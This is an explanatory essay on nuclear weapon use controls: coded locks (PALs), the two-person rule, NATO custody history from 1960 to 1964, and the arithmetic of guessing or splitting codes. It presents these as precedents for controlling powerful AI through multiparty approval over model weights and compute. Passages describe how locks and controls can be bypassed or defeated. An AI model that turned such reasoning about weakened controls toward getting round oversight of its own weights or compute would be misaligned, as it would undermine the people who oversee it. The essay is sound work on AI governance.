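# Nuclear weapon locks and two-person rules as precedents for controlling AI

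## What nuclear use controls do, and how they differ from one another

Nuclear use controls are the locks, codes, keys and staffing rules that nuclear-armed states use to try to ensure their weapons work only on a proper order. The United States began fitting coded locks to some of its weapons in the early 1960s, and other nuclear states have since developed their own mixes of hardware and procedure. Some AI researchers and officials now cite these controls as a model for deciding who may direct a powerful AI system and how many people must agree before anyone does something dangerous with it. The nuclear controls do quite different things, and how good the comparison is depends on what each one does.

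Nuclear use controls all respond to one problem, which the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma. A nuclear weapon should always work when the legitimate authority orders its use, and never otherwise. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) still describes this as a strict requirement on the American system. Crews must be able to carry out a president's launch order in any conditions, and no weapon may launch or detonate by accident or without presidential authority. The "always" half comes from deterrence, because an enemy who expects a surprise attack to cut off the order to retaliate has less reason to hold back.

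Specialists use "positive control" for the assurance that a weapon will work on a proper order, and "negative control" for the assurance that nobody can use it without one. *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (Narang, 2019) uses the terms this way. The American military often uses "positive control" more broadly. *Nuclear Surety*, from the US Department of Defense, requires the department's weapons to be "safe, secure, and under positive control". The phrase there means something like firm control in general, and preventing misuse is a large part of that.

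### Why more of one tends to mean less of the other

The two kinds of assurance conflict mainly because time is short. According to the Congressional Research Service, missiles fired from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles fired from submarines near the coast in perhaps half that time. Every extra approval has to be given before the missiles arrive, and everyone whose approval is required has to be alive and reachable.

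Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, gives one example of loosening control and one of tightening it. A government that fears a surprise attack can give its commanders permission in advance to fire, which specialists call predelegation. This speeds up the response but makes an unwanted launch more likely, because fewer people can prevent one. A government that worries more about its own officers can supervise every step of readying and firing the weapons. This slows the response and gives an enemy a better chance of preventing it altogether by striking the arsenal or the leadership first.

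Narang describes the same choice by what happens when communications fail. A force that favours negative control fails safe, meaning its weapons stay unusable without word from the centre. A force that favours positive control fails deadly, meaning the people who have the weapons can fire them even if the leadership is dead or out of contact. No state can keep its force fail-safe throughout a war, because somebody in the field has to fire the weapons. Narang therefore argues that every state eventually hands over the ability to use nuclear weapons, and that the interesting question is when. Arceneaux also sorts states by when they would hand it over, placing Russia and North Korea among those that would do so early in a crisis and China among those that would wait until late. Russia has coded locks, but Arceneaux expects it would probably remove them while mobilising. A lock used throughout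 peacetime may therefore be gone by the time fighting starts, when a frightened officer is most likely to want to fire.

*Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares launch procedures in all nine nuclear-armed states and finds no evidence that adversaries see states requiring a collective decision as less credible than states that leave it to one leader. This is some reason to think that adding a person to the top-level decision weakens deterrence only slightly. But no state has ever had to find out whether a collective order would get through after a real attack.

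"Never" covers both accidents and misuse, and the US government sets numerical limits for accidental detonation. Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation may not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in a crash, fire or similar accident. The Department of Defense lists no such figure for deliberate misuse. Its directive *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) defines use control as measures that allow authorized use and "prevent or delay" unauthorized use, and explains that "prevent" means making an event less likely, without absolute assurance. The department is probably right not to set a figure for misuse, because engineers can estimate how a warhead behaves in burning fuel, but a probability for a determined insider would be close to guesswork.

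### Four controls that people confuse

The Department of Defense defines custody as responsibility for controlling a weapon's transfer and movement and access to it, so custody rules determine who guards a weapon and who may hand it to whom. They matter most where one country's weapon would fly on another country's aircraft. Under the procedure in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), an American custodial unit keeps such a weapon and transfers it only after valid orders have come by two routes, one through NATO's commanders to the allied unit and one through American commanders to the custodians. Arrangements in which two governments must each act are called dual key. Custody is partly a legal responsibility, however, and a sentry can have custody of a bomb without being able to stop the people standing next to it.

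The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or to carry out a critical step alone. The Department of Defense calls for at least two people whom it has screened for reliability, each of whom knows the task well enough to notice the other's incorrect or unauthorized actions. Equipment sometimes helps enforce the rule. Wellerstein's *Two-man rule* (2018) describes American missile silos in which the two launch keys turn in switches too far apart for one person to operate both in the time allowed. Other countries use the phrase more loosely. Lewis and Tertrais found that it can refer to two people who must physically act together, an official who verifies whoever is giving the order, or two chains of command, such as one for launchers and one for warheads. Almost every nuclear state claims to have some version of the rule, so an outsider can learn very little from the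 claim alone.

Authentication codes prove that an order comes from someone entitled to give it. They don't unlock anything.

Enabling codes unlock a weapon or its delivery system but don't prove who sent them. The best-known lock that uses one is the permissive action link, or PAL, a coded lock in or attached to a nuclear weapon that keeps anyone from arming it until they enter the right code. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, lists the people a PAL should keep out: enemy countries, terrorists, American troops who have gone rogue or come under pressure, and America's own allies, who were the original motivation. Narang stresses that a PAL only delays use, since someone with enough time and skill might get round it. Other enabling codes unlock the delivery system, not the warhead. The Department of Defense distinguishes PALs from the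 Positive Enable System, which requires a code before an intercontinental missile can launch. That system restrains a launch crew but would not hinder a thief who had taken the warhead off the missile.

### One order, from a president to a crew

Suppose a US president orders a strike with a single land-based missile. Several controls were applied long before the order. The warhead has been in military custody for years, and technicians have only gone near it in pairs. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) explains that the military unlocks the PAL before fitting the warhead to a silo-based or submarine-launched missile, so the lock is already open when the president gives the order.

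The president then has to prove their identity. A military aide nearby carries the "football", a satchel of strike options, and the president or an aide carries a card of identification codes called the "biscuit". An officer in the Pentagon's command centre reads out a challenge and the president answers from the card. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) reports that the exchange may be just two letters of the military alphabet. It only confirms the president's identity. Neither the card nor the satchel contains a code that would unlock a warhead, and no one else has to agree, since the president has sole authority to order nuclear use.

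Next, officers in the command centre turn the decision into a message of about 150 characters. According to Blair's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018), it contains the war plan, the time to begin, an unlock code, and an authentication code for the crews to check. Lewis and Tertrais say the message passes, in principle, through the operations centre of Strategic Command in Nebraska. Blair, however, says the Pentagon sends it straight to the crews, which would leave the general in Nebraska no real chance to delay it.

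At the missile base, at least two officers take a sealed card from a safe and compare its code with the one in the message. If the codes match, they enter the unlock code (the enabling step) and set the target. The two-person rule applies most literally at launch, which normally requires four people, two in each of two separate underground capsules, to turn their keys at the same time.

The order goes through two authentications. The exchange with the biscuit establishes that the order came from the president, and the code in the crew's safe establishes that the message came from the command system. Blair points out that crews whose codes match assume the president gave the order, even though the Pentagon's command centre and its alternates hold all the codes in the message. On that description, a crew could not tell a president's order from one that officers in a command centre had put together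 by themselves. The two-person rule and discipline inside the command centre guard against such an order.

The enabling code restrains people only until someone sends it. For a small strike, crews would normally receive a selective code that works only for certain missiles. Blair and colleagues worry that a president who expects to lose contact might instead release the universal code so that the military can go on fighting. Every crew could then fire everything it had. Changing the codes afterwards would take about a day at a missile base, and submarines might need days or weeks to return to port for new ones. Until then, the only protection would be the keys and the people holding them, and the crews of two of a squadron's five capsules could together launch its 50 missiles.

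No control along this path tests whether the strike is a good idea. A coded lock tests whether somebody has the code, so it opens for a thief who has it as readily as for an officer. The two-person rule ensures that a qualified colleague is present and cooperates. *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* makes the same distinction between the many checks on whether an order is procedurally valid and the few on whether an attack is justified. In *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher describes a matching shift in American reform. Earlier changes dealt with rogue commanders and mistakes in the field, while current proposals aim to prevent an unwise first strike.

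A second officer, unlike a lock, can doubt whether a launch order is justified, but the officer's formal task is only to confirm that the order is genuine. Any judgment beyond that is a matter of personal conscience. Lewis and Tertrais mention a submarine captain who said that, if a launch order came in peacetime, he would insist on confirmation and a justification. They expect, however, that military discipline would prevail in the vast majority of cases, especially during a crisis, and the order would be carried out.

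### Weights, compute and the two uses of the precedent

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust during training until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, and can often retrain it to remove its developer's restrictions. A thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice for some time. Compute means the specialised chips, and the data centres full of them, that developers use to train and run models. Chips are closer to a warhead because they are physical objects that take up space, and they also draw a great deal of electricity.

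People in AI debates use the nuclear precedent for two purposes. One is to argue for multiparty approval, under which no single person could copy out the weights of a powerful model or start a very large computing job. The system would refuse unless a set number of named parties agreed, such as three of five. This idea comes from the two-person rule. If the chips themselves enforce it with cryptographic keys, it also borrows from the enabling code.

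The other argument is for sharing safety technology with rivals. It draws on episodes such as the American offer of PAL technology to the Soviet Union in 1971, which Bellovin mentions. If a theft or a rogue operator in one country could hurt everyone, a government may gain by helping its competitors secure their systems. The two arguments rely on different periods of history, and either could be right without the other.

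Both depend on what particular controls did in particular places, and a few questions help to get at that:

- Who could act alone before the control existed? If nobody could, the control solved a smaller problem than its reputation suggests.
- Which act did it stop: theft, a launch by one officer, use by an ally, or something else?
- Who held the code? In the American launch above it is the command centres, although most people would probably say the president.
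- Who resisted the control, and on what grounds? Armed services that fear for "always" have reasons that a company with a deadline might share.
- How did people get round it, or how could they have?
- Whom did it leave unchecked?

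## American weapons in NATO Europe and the first coded locks, 1960 to 1964

In 1960 the person best placed to use an American nuclear weapon without permission was probably an allied pilot in a fighter-bomber already carrying one. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 barred foreign governments from possessing American nuclear weapons, but NATO's plans relied on allied crews to deliver them. American officials reconciled the plans with the law by saying that the weapons stayed in US custody. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) traces this use of "custody" to December 1957, when Secretary of State John Foster Dulles offered the alliance warheads that Americans would hold in peacetime and release if war broke out. The Act never mentions custody. NATO's military headquarters took custody to mean enough American control that an outsider could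 get at a weapon only by force, but did not specify how much force.

The arrangement was fairly secure for slower weapons. The warhead of an Honest John, a short-range rocket, normally stayed in storage. If commanders fitted it to the rocket in a crisis, an American custodian kept the arming plug and inserted it only after authenticating an order. Without the plug, an ally who seized the rocket could not have detonated the warhead.

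Faster weapons were harder to fit into this scheme. When Congress loosened the Act in 1958, Pentagon witnesses had assured it that nuclear components would be kept apart from the aircraft and missiles that carried them. But in January 1960 NATO's supreme commander, the American general Lauris Norstad, decided to keep part of the allied strike force on Quick Reaction Alert with complete nuclear weapons aboard. The procedures took effect that July. The Pentagon and the State Department argued that the United States still had custody because no aircraft was allowed to take off with its bomb until an American authority released the weapon, though the bomb had no device to enforce this rule.

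### Two keys for the missiles

The Thor missiles in Britain and the Jupiters in Italy and Turkey had raised the same problem a little earlier. Their warheads had to stay on the missiles, because storing a vital part separately would have slowed the launch too much and might have made the system less safe. The remedy was a dual-key system, in which the host country's crew operated the missile but an American officer and an allied officer each had to turn a key to launch it.

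Officials and members of Congress disagreed about the legal status of this arrangement. The Department of Defense maintained that the American's power to block a launch counted as full possession of the warhead. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, thought it was joint custody and that Congress should change the law to say so. Representative Chet Holifield, who succeeded him as chairman, thought the United States lost custody once an allied aircraft took off with an American weapon. The committee also resented how it had found out about the two-key system. Ramey, its staff director, wrote in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that the Pentagon did not officially tell the committee about the system until the committee asked. The system officially stayed secret even after reporters had toured a Thor base and published photographs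 of it.

The dual key gave the United States a veto at the launch console, but troops who overpowered the American officer holding the key would have had both keys. The United States had less control over aircraft on alert, which had no shared console, so a pilot could start the engine and leave.

### What Agnew saw on the runway

The Joint Committee had nine members from each house and a legal right to know what the Pentagon was doing with atomic energy. In November and December 1960, a subcommittee under Holifield inspected NATO bases in Europe. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went along.

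Agnew told one story from the trip for the rest of his life. In the version that Arms Control Wonk's *Greetings from Los Alamos* reproduces, a German or Turkish aircraft stood on the runway with live nuclear weapons and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot. Agnew told him to shoot the bomb. The passage describes the details as hazy, and an account that Gizmodo quotes rests on Agnew's recollection years later, so the dialogue may have changed in retelling. The underlying situation is better documented, because the subcommittee complained in its report about complete weapons "on planes on the pad".

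Holifield described the trip more soberly to a closed hearing in September 1962 (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *Executive Session*, 1962). He said the United States technically had custody of the weapons, but for practical purposes had turned them over to friendly nations and kept "just a token custody". He worried about sabotage and espionage in countries with unstable governments or strong communist parties. At one base the Americans depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris.

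According to Holifield, Agnew then suggested putting an electronic device on the weapons, with a master control in American hands. It would guard against seizure of the weapons or "a Colonel's Revolt", by which Holifield seems to have meant allied officers acting against their own government or against NATO. A member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons, was also on the trip, and the commission's laboratories soon began work. In *Interview with Harold M. Agnew* (Palevsky, 2005), Agnew recalled that he developed the lock with Don Cotter and that the military opposed it.

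Without a lock on the bomb, the sentry had a few seconds to stop an aircraft. With one, the pilot could fly away with the bomb but could not set it off, and the Americans would have had time to respond. The lock did not settle the legal quarrel, because it did nothing to stop the pilot taking the bomb. A State Department lawyer pointed out in the department's *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961) that custody means keeping people physically away from a weapon, while control means keeping them from using it. A lock helps with control and might remove the main motive for seizing a weapon, but it could not make the runway arrangement comply with a law about possession.

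### The Joint Chiefs' first objections

The subcommittee's report reached the new Kennedy administration early in 1961. It accused the State and Defense Departments of failing to comply with the intent of the Act and recommended electronic locks. Kennedy soon stopped sending weapons to Europe for allied forces but let supplies for American forces go ahead.

In March 1961, a Pentagon official named Stern had proposed a similar idea, an "interlock" that would keep a weapon inert until someone with the key released it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, replied about two months later that nothing needed changing. In passages quoted by the State Department lawyer, they called the weapons "adequately safe, within the limits of the operational requirements imposed upon them" and argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness".

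The Chiefs were describing a real conflict between ensuring that weapons always work when ordered and ensuring that they are never used without authorization. But their sentence doesn't show that the weapons should go without locks, since a lock can be worth having if it adds a lot of safety and reduces readiness only a little. The lawyer said the sentence begged the question. He also noticed that the Chiefs vouched for the custodians' ability to destroy weapons about to fall into enemy hands but made no such promise about seizure by allies, which was what had worried the inspectors.

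He was more disturbed that the general tenor of the paper suggested field commanders who thought they were under attack would fire "almost automatically", without waiting for the president. Stern had listed premature firing by a local American commander among the dangers, alongside seizure by allied troops. The lawyer concluded that the simple mechanical interlock then within reach would help against the allied troops but do little about the American commander. Stopping the commander would take an electronic lock that someone could release from a distance over its own communications link, and Stern thought such a lock was some years away.

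The Berlin crisis made the matter urgent, and on 31 August 1961 Kennedy asked the Pentagon for ways to tighten control over nuclear weapons in Europe while the crisis lasted. The memorandum on the Pentagon's reply, *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, summarizes the findings of a task force under General Partridge. The task force judged the safeguards against unfriendly seizure adequate for weapons meant for American forces, and asked for stronger ones for weapons meant for allied units. It also wanted priority for the lock, now called the "permissive link", and custodians would receive the combination only when higher command authorized firing. But it feared that NATO's communications were so vulnerable that an enemy might destroy the weapons before that authorization could arrive.

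Kennedy let warhead shipments to the allies resume before the locks were ready. According to the National Security Archive, he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted the shipments until plans to install locks were being prepared. Notes of a *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962), held on 1 May, show that roughly a thousand more warheads were to go to Europe for allied forces, making about 1,580 by July. Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric told Holifield that the warheads would be sent before the locks were installed. The United States had already sold its allies the aircraft and missiles, he said, and could hardly refuse the warheads now. Installing the locks would have top priority, beginning with the Jupiters.

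### Wiesner's memo of 29 May 1962

Four weeks later Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, sent him a review of what the locks could do and what they would cost. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains both the review and the order that followed. Wiesner began by asking what the locks were for. He named four objectives, each technically harder than the one before:

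1. Stopping an individual psychotic. Existing safeguards had already achieved this at least in part, Wiesner wrote, and the available lock would add further and "probably decisive" protection.
2. Meeting the legal and political requirements of American control. He considered this outside the scope of a technical review and gave no verdict.
3. Preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces during high tension or actual combat. The lock would "certainly deter" it, which is a weaker claim than saying that it would prevent it.
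4. Making sure that nobody could use a weapon after an organised group or a foreign power had seized it by force. No available device could fully do this. It would take further work on weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tried to get round the lock.

Agnew's colonel falls partly under the third objective and partly under the fourth. The lock would probably stop him from using the bomb immediately, but Wiesner would not guarantee that it would hold if the colonel had a secure base, some engineers and a few weeks.

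The hardware also varied by weapon. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some bombs could not easily take one, so for the time being a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for their arming plug. The plugs for those bombs, short-range missiles and the 8-inch nuclear shell would go into safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no solution for the Davy Crockett. Because it was very small and might be deployed far forward, it was among the weapons that a frightened unit could most easily have fired on its own.

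He then set out five options for a crash programme:

| Option | Weapons to be locked | Finished by | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert (four per squadron) | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| III | All weapons for allied forces, including the British | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
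| IV | Option III, plus weapons for US forces committed to NATO, except those on American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| V | Option IV, plus American weapons based in Britain and those for carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

By White House figures, locking every weapon meant for an ally would have cost $10.2 million. Option V included this and another $13.2 million for locks on weapons that only Americans handled. Wiesner thought even the largest sum was relatively small, and told Kennedy he could therefore decide based only on his policy objective.

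He also recommended that, whatever Kennedy chose, future weapons should have an improved lock built into their electronics, so that the option of using the lock would always exist, and the laboratories should study warheads that would destroy themselves if tampered with.

Kennedy chose option V. In National Security Action Memorandum 160 of 6 June 1962, he committed the government to buying locks for all current and future nuclear weapons in NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. He asked the Secretary of Defense for an installation schedule and the State Department for advice on the political problems of assigning some weapons to Americans and some to allies. He also ordered urgent research into more advanced locks. He did not specify in the memorandum who should hold the combinations.

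### The hearing of September 1962

The administration asked Congress for $23.3 million, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had started the push for locks, objected to the scope of the plan. On 18 September the committee met General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who was about to succeed Norstad in Europe. Holifield told him that the executive branch "went a little bit further than we had anticipated". The committee saw no need for locks on weapons aboard American ships or wholly in American hands, where they might cause obstruction or delay. It wanted operational experience with the locks before anyone fitted them to every system.

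The 1978 Department of Defense history reports the committee's position differently, listing a lock "on all weapons in NATO Europe" among the subcommittee's original recommendations. The historian may have compressed a narrower proposal, or the members may have reconsidered once the navy's carriers came under discussion. Either way, by 1962 they wanted locks used selectively, to guard against saboteurs, spies and political instability in the countries where the weapons were kept. Holifield mentioned France, where gunmen had recently put seven bullets through President de Gaulle's car and nobody could be sure who would succeed him.

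The committee blamed the administration's preference for treating all NATO countries alike. The administration had recently decided not to let allied alert aircraft carry two-stage weapons, the more powerful thermonuclear kind, and had then taken them off American alert aircraft as well. Holifield thought this was wrong because the law required a separate judgement about each country. The administration's reasons were largely diplomatic, since putting locks only on allied weapons would have shown the Germans and Italians that Washington did not trust them. This probably helped push Kennedy towards the widest option, although his order gives no reasons.

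Lemnitzer accepted that locks had a use "in certain areas", but he objected to installing them too quickly, or at all, on weapons that no foreigner could reach. He said everyone knew that communications in a nuclear war would be tenuous. An American unit might be unable to use its weapons because a nuclear explosion had destroyed the headquarters that held the codes. He warned that a lock rushed into service could leave American forces "disarmed in effect".

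Wiesner had answered this worry nearly four months earlier. He wrote that the combinations could be held "at any echelon of command", and that the American custodial officer could keep them himself if circumstances required it. The weapons would then be as ready as they had been without locks. He also observed that a headquarters able to transmit an order to fire could transmit a combination with it, and that any control at all required some such link.

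The second argument is stronger. A unit that waits for an order to fire already depends on its communications, and adding a few digits to the message makes little difference if the staff can manage the codes. Wiesner admitted that managing them could become very complex if each weapon had its own number. The lock disarms only a unit that would otherwise have fired without hearing from anyone. Lemnitzer didn't say that commanders should do so, but his example of a unit cut off by the loss of its headquarters is hard to understand unless somebody expected it to go on fighting with nuclear weapons, either on permission given in advance or on its own judgement. The State Department's lawyer had found the same expectation in the Chiefs' 1961 paper.

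The first argument involves a bigger concession than it seems to. Once the custodian has the number, the lock is no obstacle to the American unit, which then has both the weapon and the means to open it. Wiesner acknowledged this when he wrote that releasing the numbers would restore the "state of readiness and control" that existed before the programme. The lock would still offer some protection against the pilot on the runway, who would have to get the number from the custodian before he could use the bomb. That is better than relying on a teenager's aim, but it again depends on one person's resistance to threats. The numbers would most likely be sent down in a severe crisis, when Wiesner's third danger, unauthorized use under high tension, would be greatest.

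Buying the locks therefore settled less than either side suggested, because their effect depended on who held the combinations. If a high headquarters held them, the locks would restrain American commanders as well as allied ones, and Lemnitzer's fear would have some basis. If the custodians held them, his fear would largely disappear, but so would most of the reason for locking weapons that only Americans handled.

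### Whose hands worried Washington

The events of 1960 to 1962 suggest that the first locks came from concern about weapons shared with allies, rather than from civilian distrust of American generals, the common explanation. Agnew's idea came from an inspection of allied bases, the gap that the Partridge task force found was in weapons meant for allied units, and the first locks were to go on Jupiters in Italy and Turkey. The members of Congress who pressed hardest for locks opposed putting them on purely American weapons.

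There is some truth in the story. Stern and the State Department's lawyer did worry about American commanders, and Wiesner's third objective lists "our own" forces before allied ones. Dean Acheson, the former Secretary of State who advised Kennedy on NATO, had warned that without effective safeguards a conventional battle might automatically turn into a nuclear one. Even Norstad, according to *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from front-line units that might feel driven to use them or lose them. These people feared what a major or colonel might do if the enemy was approaching and he couldn't reach his superiors, and none of them described a general in Washington who wanted a war.

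Locks on American-held weapons were a smaller concern that grew once the programme existed. The White House gave the NATO locks the highest national priority in March 1963 (The President and the Bomb, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*). The plan was still changing in July 1964, a month before Wiesner's finishing date, when the Deputy Secretary of Defense wrote to Bundy about a modified installation on various weapons. The Navy, whose carriers had been in option V, resisted coded locks for much longer. The government had also taken up the idea for the Minuteman, a long-range missile that was kept in silos in the United States and that no ally had any part in launching. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a paper from August 1963 on a permissive link for it.

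## How a permissive action link works

The switch inside the first coded locks was originally meant to protect against accidents. Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, had been fitting missile warheads with sensors that kept them from arming until they had gone through a real flight. These sensors were no use on demolition charges, which soldiers carry into place and leave there. Sandia engineer Don Wilkes had invented an electromechanical switch that could be used instead. It sat inside the weapon and closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, calls the series a code, "but not in a cryptographic sense". It only had to be a signal that a crash or a fire was very unlikely to produce by chance.

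Wilkes's colleagues Don Cotter and Leon Smith described the switch to Harold Agnew at a routine briefing in 1960. After touring the NATO bases that December, Agnew realised that the switch could serve as the lock the weapons there lacked. Engineers called the device a Prescribed Action Link until the armed services insisted on "Permissive".

In an early version, two custodians connected a decoder to the weapon by cable and turned its knobs to the right four digits. Gears inside the weapon then turned for 30 seconds to two and a half minutes until the switch closed. This unlocked the weapon, but the crew still had to arm it, and on most weapons the flight sensors had to detect a flight.

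Stevens stresses that Sandia used separate hardware and separate design teams for the lock and the safety switches because the two should close at different times. A safety switch should close as late as possible, once the weapon is irrevocably on its way to a target. A PAL should close soon after a valid order arrives, so that the crew is ready in time.

This difference in timing caused trouble with the B61-5, a bomb that F-4 fighters carried on alert in Europe. The ageing F-4 had no equipment for sending the bomb's safety signal in flight, so someone had to operate or bypass the safety switch on the ground. Stevens argued that the loading crew should send the signal when they entered the PAL code, which he understood to be about the latest they could do it. The Air Force instead bypassed the switch when loading the bomb, so its aircraft stood alert with one of the bomb's two safety devices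 disabled.

### The generations of lock

Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) lists the American locks in rough order of sophistication and includes no Category E.

| Lock | Code | After wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Three to five digits, depending on the account | No limit listed |
| Category A | Four digits, electromechanical switch | No limit listed |
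| Category B | Four digits, entered on the ground or from the aircraft | Later versions lock until someone resets them |
| Category C | One six-digit code | Locks after a limited number of tries |
| Category D | Several six-digit codes | Locks after a limited number of tries |
| Category F | Several twelve-digit codes | Locks after a limited number of tries |

Crews had to open Category A locks on the ground, which suited missiles such as the Pershing. Category B locks needed fewer wires, so crews could operate them with a controller in the cockpit. A bomb on an alert aircraft could therefore stay locked until after take-off. With Category D, a headquarters could unlock some weapons and leave others locked, because each lock accepted several codes and different groups of weapons could share a code.

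The better locks spread slowly. According to Bellovin, some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no lock in 1974, despite Kennedy's 1962 order, when the army and air force of one of those countries apparently faced off over them. In 1981, mechanical combination locks still protected about half the American weapons in Europe. The best locks therefore covered only part of the American arsenal, and for a long time the smaller part.

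### Guessing the code

A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible codes, a six-digit lock has a million, and a twelve-digit lock has a trillion. If every code is equally likely, someone who tries *k* of the *N* possible codes will open the lock with probability *k*/*N*.

If each guess takes thirty seconds, about the fastest that the early switch could open, a thief left alone with a four-digit lock could try every code in about three and a half days, and on average would find the right one in half that time. Trying every code would take nearly a year with six digits and about 950,000 years with twelve. A machine connected to a modern electronic lock might guess much faster. At a thousand guesses a second, it would try every six-digit code in 17 minutes and every twelve-digit code in about 32 years.

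A limit on tries makes the thief's speed irrelevant. If the weapon allows ten tries and then blocks further ones, the thief's chance of guessing the code is 1 in 1,000 with four digits, 1 in 100,000 with six, and 1 in 100 billion with twelve. The limit can protect the weapon better than extra digits. A machine guessing a thousand times a second at a twelve-digit lock with no limit has about 1 chance in 11,600 of opening it within a day, more than eight times the chance of a thief with ten tries at a six-digit lock.

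This calculation holds only if the code was chosen at random. A code of all zeros, like the one Minuteman missiles reportedly had for years, might be guessed on the first try. Accepting several codes for convenience also weakens the lock. According to an American description, Category D has six codes, any one of which allows arming, so the chance of guessing a valid code in ten random tries is about 1 in 17,000 rather than 1 in 100,000.

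A limit on code attempts also works against the weapon's owner. Some Category B locks could be reset, but Bellovin describes recent weapons as disabling themselves permanently after too many wrong codes, and they then have to go back to the factory. A crew that mistypes under fire could lose the weapon for the rest of the war. Intruders who can't detonate the weapon could still disable it by entering wrong codes. A government worried about theft would accept both risks, but a commander ordered to fire the weapon probably would not.

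### Two people with half a code each

Some locks applied the two-person rule to the code through split knowledge, in which each of two custodians knew only half of it. At least in principle, a custodian who had been bribed or threatened could not unlock the weapon alone.

Knowing half a code makes the rest much easier to guess. A custodian who knows two digits of a four-digit code has 100 possibilities left instead of 10,000, and could try them all in 50 minutes at thirty seconds a guess. Ten tries would have a one in ten chance of success, or one in a hundred if the code had six digits and the custodian knew three. Splitting a code this way protects well against a lone insider only if the code is long. Each half of a twelve-digit code has a million possibilities, so ten tries would have a one in 100,000 chance.

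Two custodians can share a code without this weakness. If the code is 4719, one custodian could hold 8255 and the other 6564. They find the code by adding the digits in each position and dropping any tens, so 8 and 6 make 14, which gives 4. Because the first custodian's number is random, neither number alone reveals anything about the code, and a custodian working alone would still have 10,000 possibilities to try. Bellovin mentions that cryptographers have many methods for shared control, but whether American weapons use one of them is secret. No method of splitting helps if the two custodians cooperate, or if someone at a headquarters has the whole code.

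### Picking the lock and going round it

A thief can also defeat a lock by working out the code from how the lock behaves, or by getting the weapon to work without unlocking it, and Sandia's engineers worried about both.

The first electromechanical switch was noisy, and its designers suspected that the sound might give the code away. They took a prototype to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-making and code-breaking agency, whose specialists spent about two weeks trying to find the code and failed. John Kane, a Sandia engineer in the same division as Wilkes, then found a way to do it after some experiments. Sandia called this kind of attack "blackhatting", and later paid outside contractors and set up a permanent group to attack its designs. Stevens concludes from the episode that close knowledge of small switches may matter more in an attacker than independence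 from the designer.

Bypassing the lock is a more serious threat than guessing the code, because a longer code does nothing to prevent it. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who said that bypassing a PAL should be about as complicated as taking out someone's tonsils "from the wrong end". A combination lock on the outside of a weapon, covering a socket or a panel, stops people only until they find a good enough tool. To bypass a switch buried inside, they have to open a device full of high explosive, find the right part, alter the wiring and put everything back accurately enough for the weapon to work.

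Specialists disagree about how well the early locks met that standard. Bellovin calls bypassing them possible but difficult, and notes that some carried false markings to mislead anyone without the manual. Others thought someone could wire around the first switches fairly easily, so designers placed later ones deeper in the weapon. The false markings depended on the manuals staying secret. In 1961 Stevens warned that the laboratories' manuals and training courses for the armed services described the weapons' circuits in extreme detail, and he counted the copies of two of the manuals being distributed.

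Later designers tried to make tampering ruin the weapon. The Livermore laboratory in California, Los Alamos's rival, began work on this at about the time Sandia was building its first switches. When Stevens tried to soften Livermore's wording on the idea in a joint safety report, its representative threatened to withdraw the laboratory's endorsement. Sandia took over the project in 1963. Its engineers had no specification, because nobody had defined which attackers the lock should resist or what it should do to them. They finished by the middle of 1965, but the technology had no customer yet. Weapons with Category D and F locks eventually used it. The armed services' objections in 1962 had been about readiness, but this part of the delay was due less to engineering difficulty than to a lack of demand.

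The details of the later locks are still secret. Bellovin, a computer scientist who has never had a security clearance, tried to work out the design from published material on nuclear safety, and he presents the result as hypothesis. He reasons that every weapon of a given type must have some path that any detonation depends on, so a lock is best placed across that path, with a tamper-resistant skin around it. In one of his two suggested designs, switches interrupt the electricity that the detonators need. Early models might have used rotors like those in Second World War cipher machines, and newer ones a microprocessor. In the other design, the weapon stores its timing information or control program in encrypted form, and the unlock code decrypts it. He found no published evidence that any weapon encrypts its detonation timing.

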